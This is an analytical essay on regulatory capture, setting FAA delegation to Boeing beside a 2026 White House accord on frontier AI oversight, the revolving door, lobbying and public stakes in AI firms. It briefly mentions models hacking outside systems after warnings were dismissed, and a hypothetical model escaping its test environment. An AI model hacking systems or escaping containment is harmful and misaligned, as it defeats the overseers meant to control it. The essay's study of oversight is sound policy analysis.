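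MCAS was the kind of new system that the FAA should have examined itself. The agency did keep the relevant safety documents at first, but later delegated them to Boeing. The House committee found that important facts then failed to reach the right officials:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about this told the FAA.
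- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. Boeing later said that the meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting's record limits that name to internal use.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who allowed this did not know about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did.

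Delegation doesn't fully explain the last of these failures, because one part of the FAA knew something that another part needed to know. The representatives who kept quiet also weren't always breaking a rule. The Transportation Department's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator can therefore lack the knowledge it needs to act as a check even when no one has defied it.

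In a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former heads of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant problem.

### When managers overruled their engineers

FAA managers made some of the worst decisions after the agency's own experts had found a problem. FAA engineers thought that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Management accepted the design even though at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against it.

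In another case, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, and built about forty sets of wings before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected it on 22 February 2019 because of the risk of igniting the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. One official suspected that Boeing had built the wings first so that a refusal would look too expensive. The FAA's head of aviation safety replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they deliver nothing without approval.

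The engineers could have been wrong in both cases, but in an earlier case, later events supported the engineer. According to a former FAA colleague, the engineer had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who thought the enclosure was unnecessary. After battery fires in 2013, the FAA required a steel enclosure.

The House committee called all this regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, was also critical. The Senate investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

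The lightning case fits capture fairly well, because the loss FAA managers would have had in mind was mostly Boeing's. An internal memo from June 2019 describes something closer to fusion. In it, an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment of the 787 because the agency could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. Here the regulator gave up part of its role because it could not do the work without the company.

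The FAA did sometimes act against Boeing, though its financial penalties were small. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits over the period of most of the violations exceeded $80 billion. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX, as China, the EU and Canada had already done. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later, at great cost to the company. The objection's third premise, that a dependent state will not act against a company when it should, is therefore too strong for this case, because the FAA did act once the danger was impossible to deny, even though it had deferred to Boeing while the danger was a matter of engineering judgement.

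### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each new representative a manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with a representative's duties risk a fine. Before the FAA delegates a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. If these rules had been in force in 2012, Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS, and the FAA would have had reason to ask about the ten-second pilot reaction time.

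Boeing still pays the representatives' salaries. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general doubted that the FAA's existing structure could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The inspector general's report made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, and concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The report came too early to judge the law, but it suggests that the FAA's own first reforms had not been enough.

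### Aviation's safety record

Defenders of delegation can point out that flying became extremely safe under it. In the twenty years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. If the FAA had done all the work itself, it might have done it worse, or taken so long that airlines kept older aircraft in service.

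This record is strong evidence that delegation is compatible with safety. It is weaker evidence about the 2005 programme, because many aircraft in service had been certified under the older system and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The figures cover only American airlines, so they exclude the 346 people who died in the crashes of an Indonesian and an Ethiopian flight, both on a model the FAA had certified. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

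Delegation in aviation is also backed by other safeguards. The FAA has detailed standards, an independent board investigates accidents, and no airline can use a new design without a certificate. Frontier AI in the United States has no equivalent certificate, and its standards are much less settled.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. On 3 December, after a meeting with the companies, the White House announced dates for these layers. Its statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

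| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
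| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Company hires one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Company aims to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is more concrete now that it has dates, which the September text lacked. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model before receiving the first findings. The minimum standards are also internal, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so two companies may set quite different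 minimums.

The Accord creates no legal requirements. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but that the companies commit to them regardless.

### Supporters and critics

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that several layers of auditing would help the public trust the technology (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

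The best argument for the Accord is probably speed. Six companies promised to have auditors within about three months, while a federal law could take years. A company that breaks a public promise may also face legal claims that it misled its customers or investors.

Even one of the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had made a more basic criticism in June when discussing Executive Order 14409. He called the order a step in the right direction, but told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous systems. His criticism applies even more to the Accord, because the order at least arranges for officials to see some models before release.

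Under the Accord's second layer, as at Boeing, an internal team can find a problem and still be overruled by executives. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee should help if the team can reach it without going through the same executives.

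### Delegation or self-regulation

The Accord resembles the FAA's arrangement in who chooses and pays the inspectors, and differs from it in what happens to their findings.

| | Boeing's representatives | An AI company's outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | The company |
| Who pays? | Boeing | The company |
| Who sees the findings? | The FAA, if the representatives pass them on | A committee of the company's board |
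| Who can overrule? | The FAA, which can refuse a certificate or ground the aircraft | The company's board |

The outside auditor has less to lose by being strict than a Boeing representative does, because an auditing firm that loses a client still has others, while a representative who annoys Boeing may lose their job. But with only six signatories, a firm known for strictness could soon run out of clients, at least until audits under state law create other demand.

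The differences in the lower half of the table matter more. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can escape its test environment, and the board decides to release it anyway. The four layers do not require anyone to tell the government, and the Accord gives no official the power to stop the release. FAA managers who wanted to refuse the lightning change had the authority to do so.

A regulator can delegate only a power it has, and it can take that power back, as the FAA could have done with MCAS. No American agency has the power to certify an AI model, so the government had nothing to delegate, and the Accord is self-regulation with state endorsement.

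The endorsement still gives officials some influence. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. A company that ignored the Accord would disappoint officials who buy AI models and have other ways to put pressure on it. But they have no published standard for when to use that influence, and some of them represent agencies that want the models.

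The Accord is a poor test of the third premise. If a company ignores an auditor's warning next year and the government does nothing, the most likely reasons will be that the government did not know or had no legal power to act, and neither requires dependence on the companies. The Accord could still make officials more reluctant to act, because the president has compared it to a constitution and would be embarrassed to announce that it had failed. If Congress passed the future law that the Accord suggests and copied the four layers unchanged, the audits would become compulsory, but the government would have less power over a release than the FAA had over the 737 MAX in 2016.

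## Movement of people between AI companies and government

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee it or buy from it. Officials are not paid by the companies they oversee, as the engineers who approve Boeing's designs are, but they may have come from one or hope to work for one later. This could leave a regulator without a motive independent of the industry's, even if it has strong legal powers.

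An official who goes easy on a future employer fails in their public duty, but this isn't fusion, because the state may not depend on that employer at all. Staff movement is connected to fusion through the state's need for expertise. If only the labs train people who can test frontier models, the government has to hire from the labs and will keep losing staff to them.

### Leniency, toughness or a shared outlook

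The most familiar hypothesis, which economists call rent seeking or a quid pro quo, is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. They can do this without a deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, while officials who hope for a job can observe whom the industry has hired before. If this hypothesis is right, officials should favour the particular firms that may hire them, especially when those firms are recruiting.

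The human capital hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite, that officials who later leave for the industry will be stricter while in office than those who stay. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants lawyers who know how to win such cases, so ambitious officials show their skill by being tough.

Officials may also come to share an industry's knowledge and outlook even when they are not thinking about their careers. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, deal constantly with companies' defence lawyers but hardly ever with the lawyers who sue companies for investors. ProMarket suggests that SEC lawyers may absorb the defence side's hostility to such lawsuits. If this hypothesis is right, even officials who never leave government would tend to sympathise with the industry as a whole, including firms that would never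 hire them.

People who enter government from an industry can bring its outlook with them. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and proposed a different risk of capture, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes as SEC division heads exposing the agency to cultural biases.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

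The best evidence for leniency comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Law firms file most of the applications and like to hire former examiners. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. These data make it possible to compare how the same examiner treated different firms and how the same firm fared with different examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each narrow technical field, so examiners can't favour a firm by choosing its easy cases.

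Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents per hundred applications. This could have an innocent explanation, such as an examiner joining a firm after being impressed by its applications. But other results make that less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. In the strictest comparison, the effect was 5 extra patents per hundred applications, against 8.5 for the firm that hired them.
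- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, and the university's location also predicted where they would find work. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through. But Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results don't justify cooling-off rules, which make officials wait before joining a company they oversaw. Such rules could discourage talented people from becoming examiners.

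### Enforcement lawyers and bank regulators

The SEC evidence favours the human capital hypothesis. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers who litigated civil cases about misleading accounts. An earlier version covered 336 lawyers and cases from 1990 to 2007. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive. They were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant.

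The sample includes only cases that reached litigation, so it misses the earlier stage, when leniency would be easiest to hide. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could quietly drop a case before litigation, and it would never enter the data. An investigator at a watchdog group told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that current and former SEC employees had been in contact long before investigations reached litigation.

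*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More people both joined and left regulators when enforcement was intense. The paper concludes that this pattern fits better with "regulatory schooling", in which work at a regulator teaches skills that banks will pay for, than with a quid pro quo.

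Lucca and colleagues also found that regulators were struggling to keep their staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different things. The patent study can detect a favour to one firm. The SEC study compares lawyers with each other, so a lawyer would still look tough if she was strict in nine cases and lenient in a tenth against a client of the firm she hoped to join. The banking study compares states and periods and doesn't follow individual decisions.

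The jobs also differ. A trial lawyer shows toughness in open court, where firms that might want to hire someone tough can see it. An examiner who rejects an application mostly annoys the law firm that filed it, and supervisors approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny. I therefore expect leniency mainly where few people see a decision and a refusal shows no particular skill.

There are only a few frontier developers, so someone who tests frontier models can guess who a future employer might be more easily than a patent examiner can, and may have a reason to go easy on that company. But finding a dangerous flaw is impressive work, and a lab's safety team might well hire someone for it. The incentive to find flaws is weaker if nobody outside the agency sees the work, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026.

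### Executives in uniform and investors in the White House

On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time officers in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) states that the unit's purpose is to "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation". MeriTalk's *Army Recruits Major AI Tech Execs Into Innovation Corps* lists the four, all of whom became lieutenant colonels: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil, and Bob McGrew, who was OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024.

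Most of these officers kept their company jobs, so they already knew who their next employer would be. An Army spokesman said the service would try to prevent conflicts of interest, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In June 2026, the Army commissioned a second group, including executives from the internet company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill, and ethics watchdogs again raised concerns (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*).

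There is little sign that the commissions helped companies win contracts. Google, Anthropic and xAI had nobody in the first group but got Defense Department agreements as large as OpenAI's that summer. Meta had someone in the group and did not get one. The officers also advise the Army as a buyer of technology and don't regulate anyone. They could still make the Army more dependent on their companies by steering it towards the products they know.

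Investments create a more immediate conflict than a possible future job. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect their work. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some technology investments. A waiver puts the conflict on record, but in this case the president's own staff decided whether the conflict was small enough to allow.

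Sacks reportedly helped to shorten the review period in Executive Order 14409 after he stepped down. An investor in AI companies would want a shorter review, but so would anyone who believed that reviews hold American companies back. By then he had joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from that council. In October, Trump gave the job of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

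### Moves between labs and testing bodies

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that it did so once the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to "move in a different direction" and that Burns was still onboarding (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)).

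The replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

When Burns was removed, CAISI lost a director who knew from the inside how labs work. The removal counts against the objection, because a government that was merging with the labs would be unlikely to dismiss someone for having worked at one. But it doesn't show much concern for independence. The reports cite Burns's time at Anthropic as the problem, not the earlier job at OpenAI, so the government's quarrel with Anthropic is a likelier explanation than a general rule about conflicts of interest.

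Other people have moved from AI companies to government or from government to AI companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, once advised British prime minister Boris Johnson. Willison (2026) mentioned this political experience when Graham was reportedly about to meet Commerce Department officials about the June export controls.

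Moves between AI companies and government have not stopped either side from acting against the other. UK AISI published damaging findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models despite employing people from the labs. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board on 13 February 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026)). Two weeks later, Trump banned Claude across the government.

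### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to persuade whoever holds office, while hiring can change who holds office or what they hope to do next. Lobbyists tend to rely on past relationships with officials, as Tabakovic and Wollmann note, while the revolving door works partly through the prospect of future jobs. American companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending, but no one has to disclose that they hope to be hired.

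OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. This was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. At the third-quarter rate, they would spend three times CAISI's annual budget in a year.

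The lobbying totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic, which planned to triple its policy team in 2026, said it would keep advocating export controls on advanced chips and greater transparency about models (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026)). More lobbying by a company that wants stricter rules is poor evidence that the industry is escaping regulation, though the company may also want rules that suit it better than they suit its rivals.

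### A researcher who tests a former employer

A safety researcher who leaves a lab to lead the government's tests of that lab's models knows where the lab's own tests are weak and which records to ask for. Few outsiders know this. The government can check most of the facts that determine whether the public gains more from her knowledge than it loses from her being less independent.

| | Points to a gain in knowledge | Points to a loss of independence |
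|---|---|---|
| Shares | She sold them or gave them up | She keeps shares that a bad test result could devalue |
| Next job | She has no arrangement to return | She is on leave and the lab is holding her job |
| Her own work | She tests models that others built after she left | She judges a model or safety method she helped build |
| Confidentiality | She may use what she knows | Her old contract forbids it |
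| Results | Colleagues without ties to the lab see the raw data | She alone decides what to report |

The shares are probably the easiest problem to solve. If she kept $2 million in shares and expected a bad result to lower their price by 5 percent, an honest report would cost her $100,000. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety concerns, gave up this kind of interest. He told Axios that he resigned two months before his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation (*Scoop*, 2026).

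A researcher's promise never to return to her old lab would help less than it seems to, because she could still hope for a job at a rival. Patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. The researcher might be too kind to the rival or too harsh on her old lab.

If a confidentiality agreement keeps a former AI lab employee from using what she learned there, the government that hires her takes on her conflicts of interest but gets little of her knowledge.

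A shared outlook is harder to detect, because she may sincerely consider a risk acceptable after years among colleagues who did. The government could ask someone from a different background to judge the same test results without seeing her conclusions. It would learn much less by comparing her record across labs. If half of CAISI's first 40 or so pre-release evaluations had concerned her old lab and she had been as lenient as the patent examiners, about two extra models would have passed, too few to distinguish from chance. The government probably could not prove bias afterwards, so it has to deal with her shares, her next job and access to the raw data before she starts.

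## National champions and the independence of regulators

A government has a stake in a company's success if it owns part of the company or has told voters that the country needs the company to win. If it also regulates the company, it can't give up this stake as easily as a researcher can sell shares in her old lab before testing its models.

A national champion is a company that a government favours because it sees the company's success as a national interest. The government may give it subsidies, cheap computing power, public contracts or diplomatic support, or buy its shares. This can make the government reluctant to regulate the company, even if no army or ministry relies on its products.

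This favour can weaken regulation in three ways:

- The state shares the company's gains. If it owns shares, a rule that lowers the company's value costs the state money, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce such a rule.
- The state treats rules as a handicap. Officials who see the company as the country's entrant in a race will ask what a safety test does to its lead.
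- The state fears the company's failure. Bankruptcy would cost jobs and public money, and would embarrass the ministers who backed the company.

In the earlier numerical example, a government could reduce its loss from a sanction by switching to another supplier. Switching helps less when the sanctioned company is a national champion, because a foreign rival's success doesn't make up for the champion's failure. The other remedy was an enforcer that gives little weight to the government's loss. European telecoms provide some evidence on whether this works.

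### State-owned telephone companies and their rivals

In the late 1990s, European governments opened their telephone markets to competition while many still owned the former monopoly. When a new company's customer called someone on the former monopoly's network, the new company had to pay the former monopoly by the minute. National regulators had the final say over this price. A high price helped the former monopoly, and the state as its owner, at the new companies' expense.

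Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these prices across the EU's 15 member countries from 1997 to 2003. Gaps in the data for Greece and Luxembourg left 101 yearly observations. They scored each regulator on 12 features that should protect it from the government, such as fixed terms for its members, a role for the legislature in appointing them and enough staff. They estimated how the price varied with the state's share in the company and with the regulator's score, controlling for the year and for how urban the country was, since networks cost less per customer in cities.

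When a regulator had about 6.5 of the 12 features, which was the average, full state ownership was associated with a price 0.38 eurocents a minute higher than full private ownership. That difference was more than a third of the average price of 1.07 eurocents. Each additional feature reduced the difference by 0.34 eurocents, so one more was enough to remove nearly all of it. With two features fewer than average, the difference would grow to about 1.07 eurocents, as much as the average price. A simpler statistical method gave a weaker effect, with two extra features needed to come close to removing the difference.

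Where the state owned no shares, the regulator's score had no detectable effect on the price. One would expect this if the features work by keeping an owner's influence out.

Edwards and Waverman found a pattern consistent with ministers putting pressure on regulators, but they did not observe any minister doing so. Prices and independence scores often stayed the same from one year to the next, so the 101 observations contain less information than 101 unrelated observations would. When Edwards and Waverman used only the first and last years, they found effects of similar size with weaker statistical support. Their score also measures legal rules, not how officials behave. Britain scored only moderately, although most experts considered its telecoms regulator the model of independence in the EU.

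France was an exception to the average. The state still owned 59 percent of France Télécom in 2003, but only Britain and Denmark had lower prices.

Telecoms regulators could favour the incumbent without openly breaking a rule, because experts disagreed about which costs the price should cover. Officials who decide what score on a hacking test makes a model dangerous have similar discretion. However, leaving a dangerous product on the market is a much more serious failure than allowing a slightly unfair telephone price, and a regulator that tolerates unfair prices might still act against a dangerous product.

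### The French nuclear authority and EDF

France's nuclear safety authority ordered EDF, which runs the country's reactors, to shut five of them for inspection when the state owned about 85 percent of the company.

The problem was excess carbon in the steel of some steam generators, which can make the steel weaker than expected. In April 2015 the authority, known as ASN, had disclosed a similar fault at a reactor under construction, and it then asked EDF to look for others. EDF identified 18 affected reactors, 12 of which had Japanese-made parts that might contain particularly high concentrations of carbon.

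EDF submitted data meant to show that the twelve reactors could run safely. It had inspected or was inspecting seven of them during planned shutdowns. On 18 October 2016, ASN ordered inspections of the other five within three months, without waiting for their next refuelling, according to ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*. Four of the five were 900-megawatt reactors and one was a 1,450-megawatt reactor, so France went without roughly 5 gigawatts of capacity for part of the winter.

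The French government had all the usual reasons to be lenient with a national champion. It owned most of EDF and relied on it for most of the country's electricity, and ASN (2017) noted that EDF was in financial difficulty. The objection's third premise, that a dependent state will not act against a company when it should, is therefore false as a general rule.

The case is slightly weaker evidence of ASN's independence than it looks, because EDF had agreed to the inspections before the order and ASN did not have to overcome open resistance. ASN also gave EDF two more weeks to inspect one reactor in January 2017, when EDF asked for the delay because cold weather threatened the electricity grid. ASN found the delay acceptable for safety (ASN, *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*, 2017). The state's dependence on EDF delayed the inspection but didn't prevent it.

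By 24 February ASN had cleared all twelve reactors to restart. According to ASN's *Anomaly in the carbon concentration of the steel*, the authority then published its letters to EDF and a chronology of their exchanges, so anyone who suspected it of favouring EDF could check what it had asked for and when.

ASN was legally independent of the government, could order a shutdown, and had a public research institute to help it check EDF's data, but it said it had too few staff. It also concluded that the French electricity system needs enough spare capacity to cope when several reactors stop at once. The equivalent for AI would be a health service or an army that could manage for a few weeks without its preferred model.

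### Public stakes in chip and AI companies

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. It converted grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production, into shares at $20.47 each (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). The stake cost $8.9 billion and was worth about $42 billion by July 2026 (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). At that value, a rule that lowered Intel's share price by 5 percent would cost the government about $2.1 billion on paper.

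The terms of the government's stake in Intel give it little control. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up the right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits. The government now has an interest in Intel's success and fewer ways to hold the company to conditions.

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, runs CAISI, and imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Intel does not train frontier models, so the shares create no direct conflict of interest for CAISI. A conflict is more likely in decisions about chip exports, where the department might have to choose between national security and the value of its own shares. Roytburg reports no case in which the department spared Intel.

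A government can share in a company's gains without owning any of it. Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. The government therefore gives up revenue whenever it refuses a licence on security grounds.

The public can't easily track the government's stakes in companies. Roytburg counted 30 deals, worth $26.7 billion, in which the government took shares or similar stakes, but the government keeps no single list of them. When the government bought into companies during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general who reported every quarter, but the newer stakes have no such overseer.

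Public stakes in AI developers are also under discussion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump said in June 2026 that voluntary stakes could become "a partnership with the American public", and supporters in the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The proposals differ greatly in how much control the stakes would carry.

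| Stake | Size | How the state gets it | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9% | Converts grants into shares | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters |
| OpenAI's proposal, July 2026 | 5% | OpenAI gives it, ideally along with other labs | Not settled |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% | A one-time tax that companies pay in shares | A public commission could block decisions |

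OpenAI's proposal was very preliminary in July and would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI presented it as a way to give the public a share of the wealth from AI. But news of it came while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a political move to win favour.

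An official who accepted shares from a company while deciding on its product would probably be breaking the law. A public stake would not enrich the official, but rejecting the product would still cost the public money. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, and a delay that lowered the company's value by 2 percent would cost the public $1 billion.

A defender of such stakes could reply that the government already shares in every profitable company's success through the 21 percent corporate tax, and nobody concludes from this that it can't regulate companies. This reply is fairly good, but tax revenue comes from the whole economy, so if OpenAI loses customers to another developer, the Treasury may lose little, while a stake in OpenAI alone would lose value. If all the labs gave equal stakes, as OpenAI hopes, the government would have less reason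 to favour one of them and more reason to avoid rules that slow them all down.

Sanders's bill would make the state a controlling owner of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress.

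Such a commission would be more powerful than CAISI, since it might stop a release from inside the company. But the same fund would initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a safety decision lowered the fund's value by 10 percent, each person's payment would fall by about $100. Voters are among the outsiders supposed to restrain the state and the companies, but under this plan they too would have a financial reason to want the release.

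A stake could also make the state more afraid that the companies will fail. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year and that xAI had lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any fall in value, since the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The government would indeed have no purchase money to lose, but if it had promised annual payments, it would still come under pressure to keep the companies healthy.

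### Mistral and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit

France defended Mistral, its national AI champion, though the state owned little of it. The Paris company, founded in 2023, was one of Europe's few hopes of competing with the American labs when the EU was negotiating its AI Act that autumn. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the general models on which other AI products are built. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. They treated rules as a handicap, arguing that Europe should not burden its own developers while those developers were trying to catch up.

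They got only part of what they wanted. The December agreement set binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. It also exempted many openly published models from some of the duties, which suited Mistral, though other open-source developers had asked for this too. A few weeks after the member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some legislators who had heard Mistral described as a European rival to the American giants.

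The episode is weak evidence of fusion. A government is entitled to argue for a weaker law while legislators are still writing it, and the other parties to the negotiation were able to refuse, and did. Enforcement would be a better test, and there it is a considerable advantage to regulate champions from a level above the state that favours them. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a French minister who wants leniency for Mistral has to ask a body that France does not control.

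Britain has less of this separation. In 2025 its science ministry set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and give the country more control over the technology. The same ministry housed UK AISI. The overlap matters little as long as AISI mostly tests American models. But if the unit backed a British company that reached the frontier, the same minister would be responsible for both the company's success and the institute that looks for faults in its models.

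### Whether rivalry between states drives rules down

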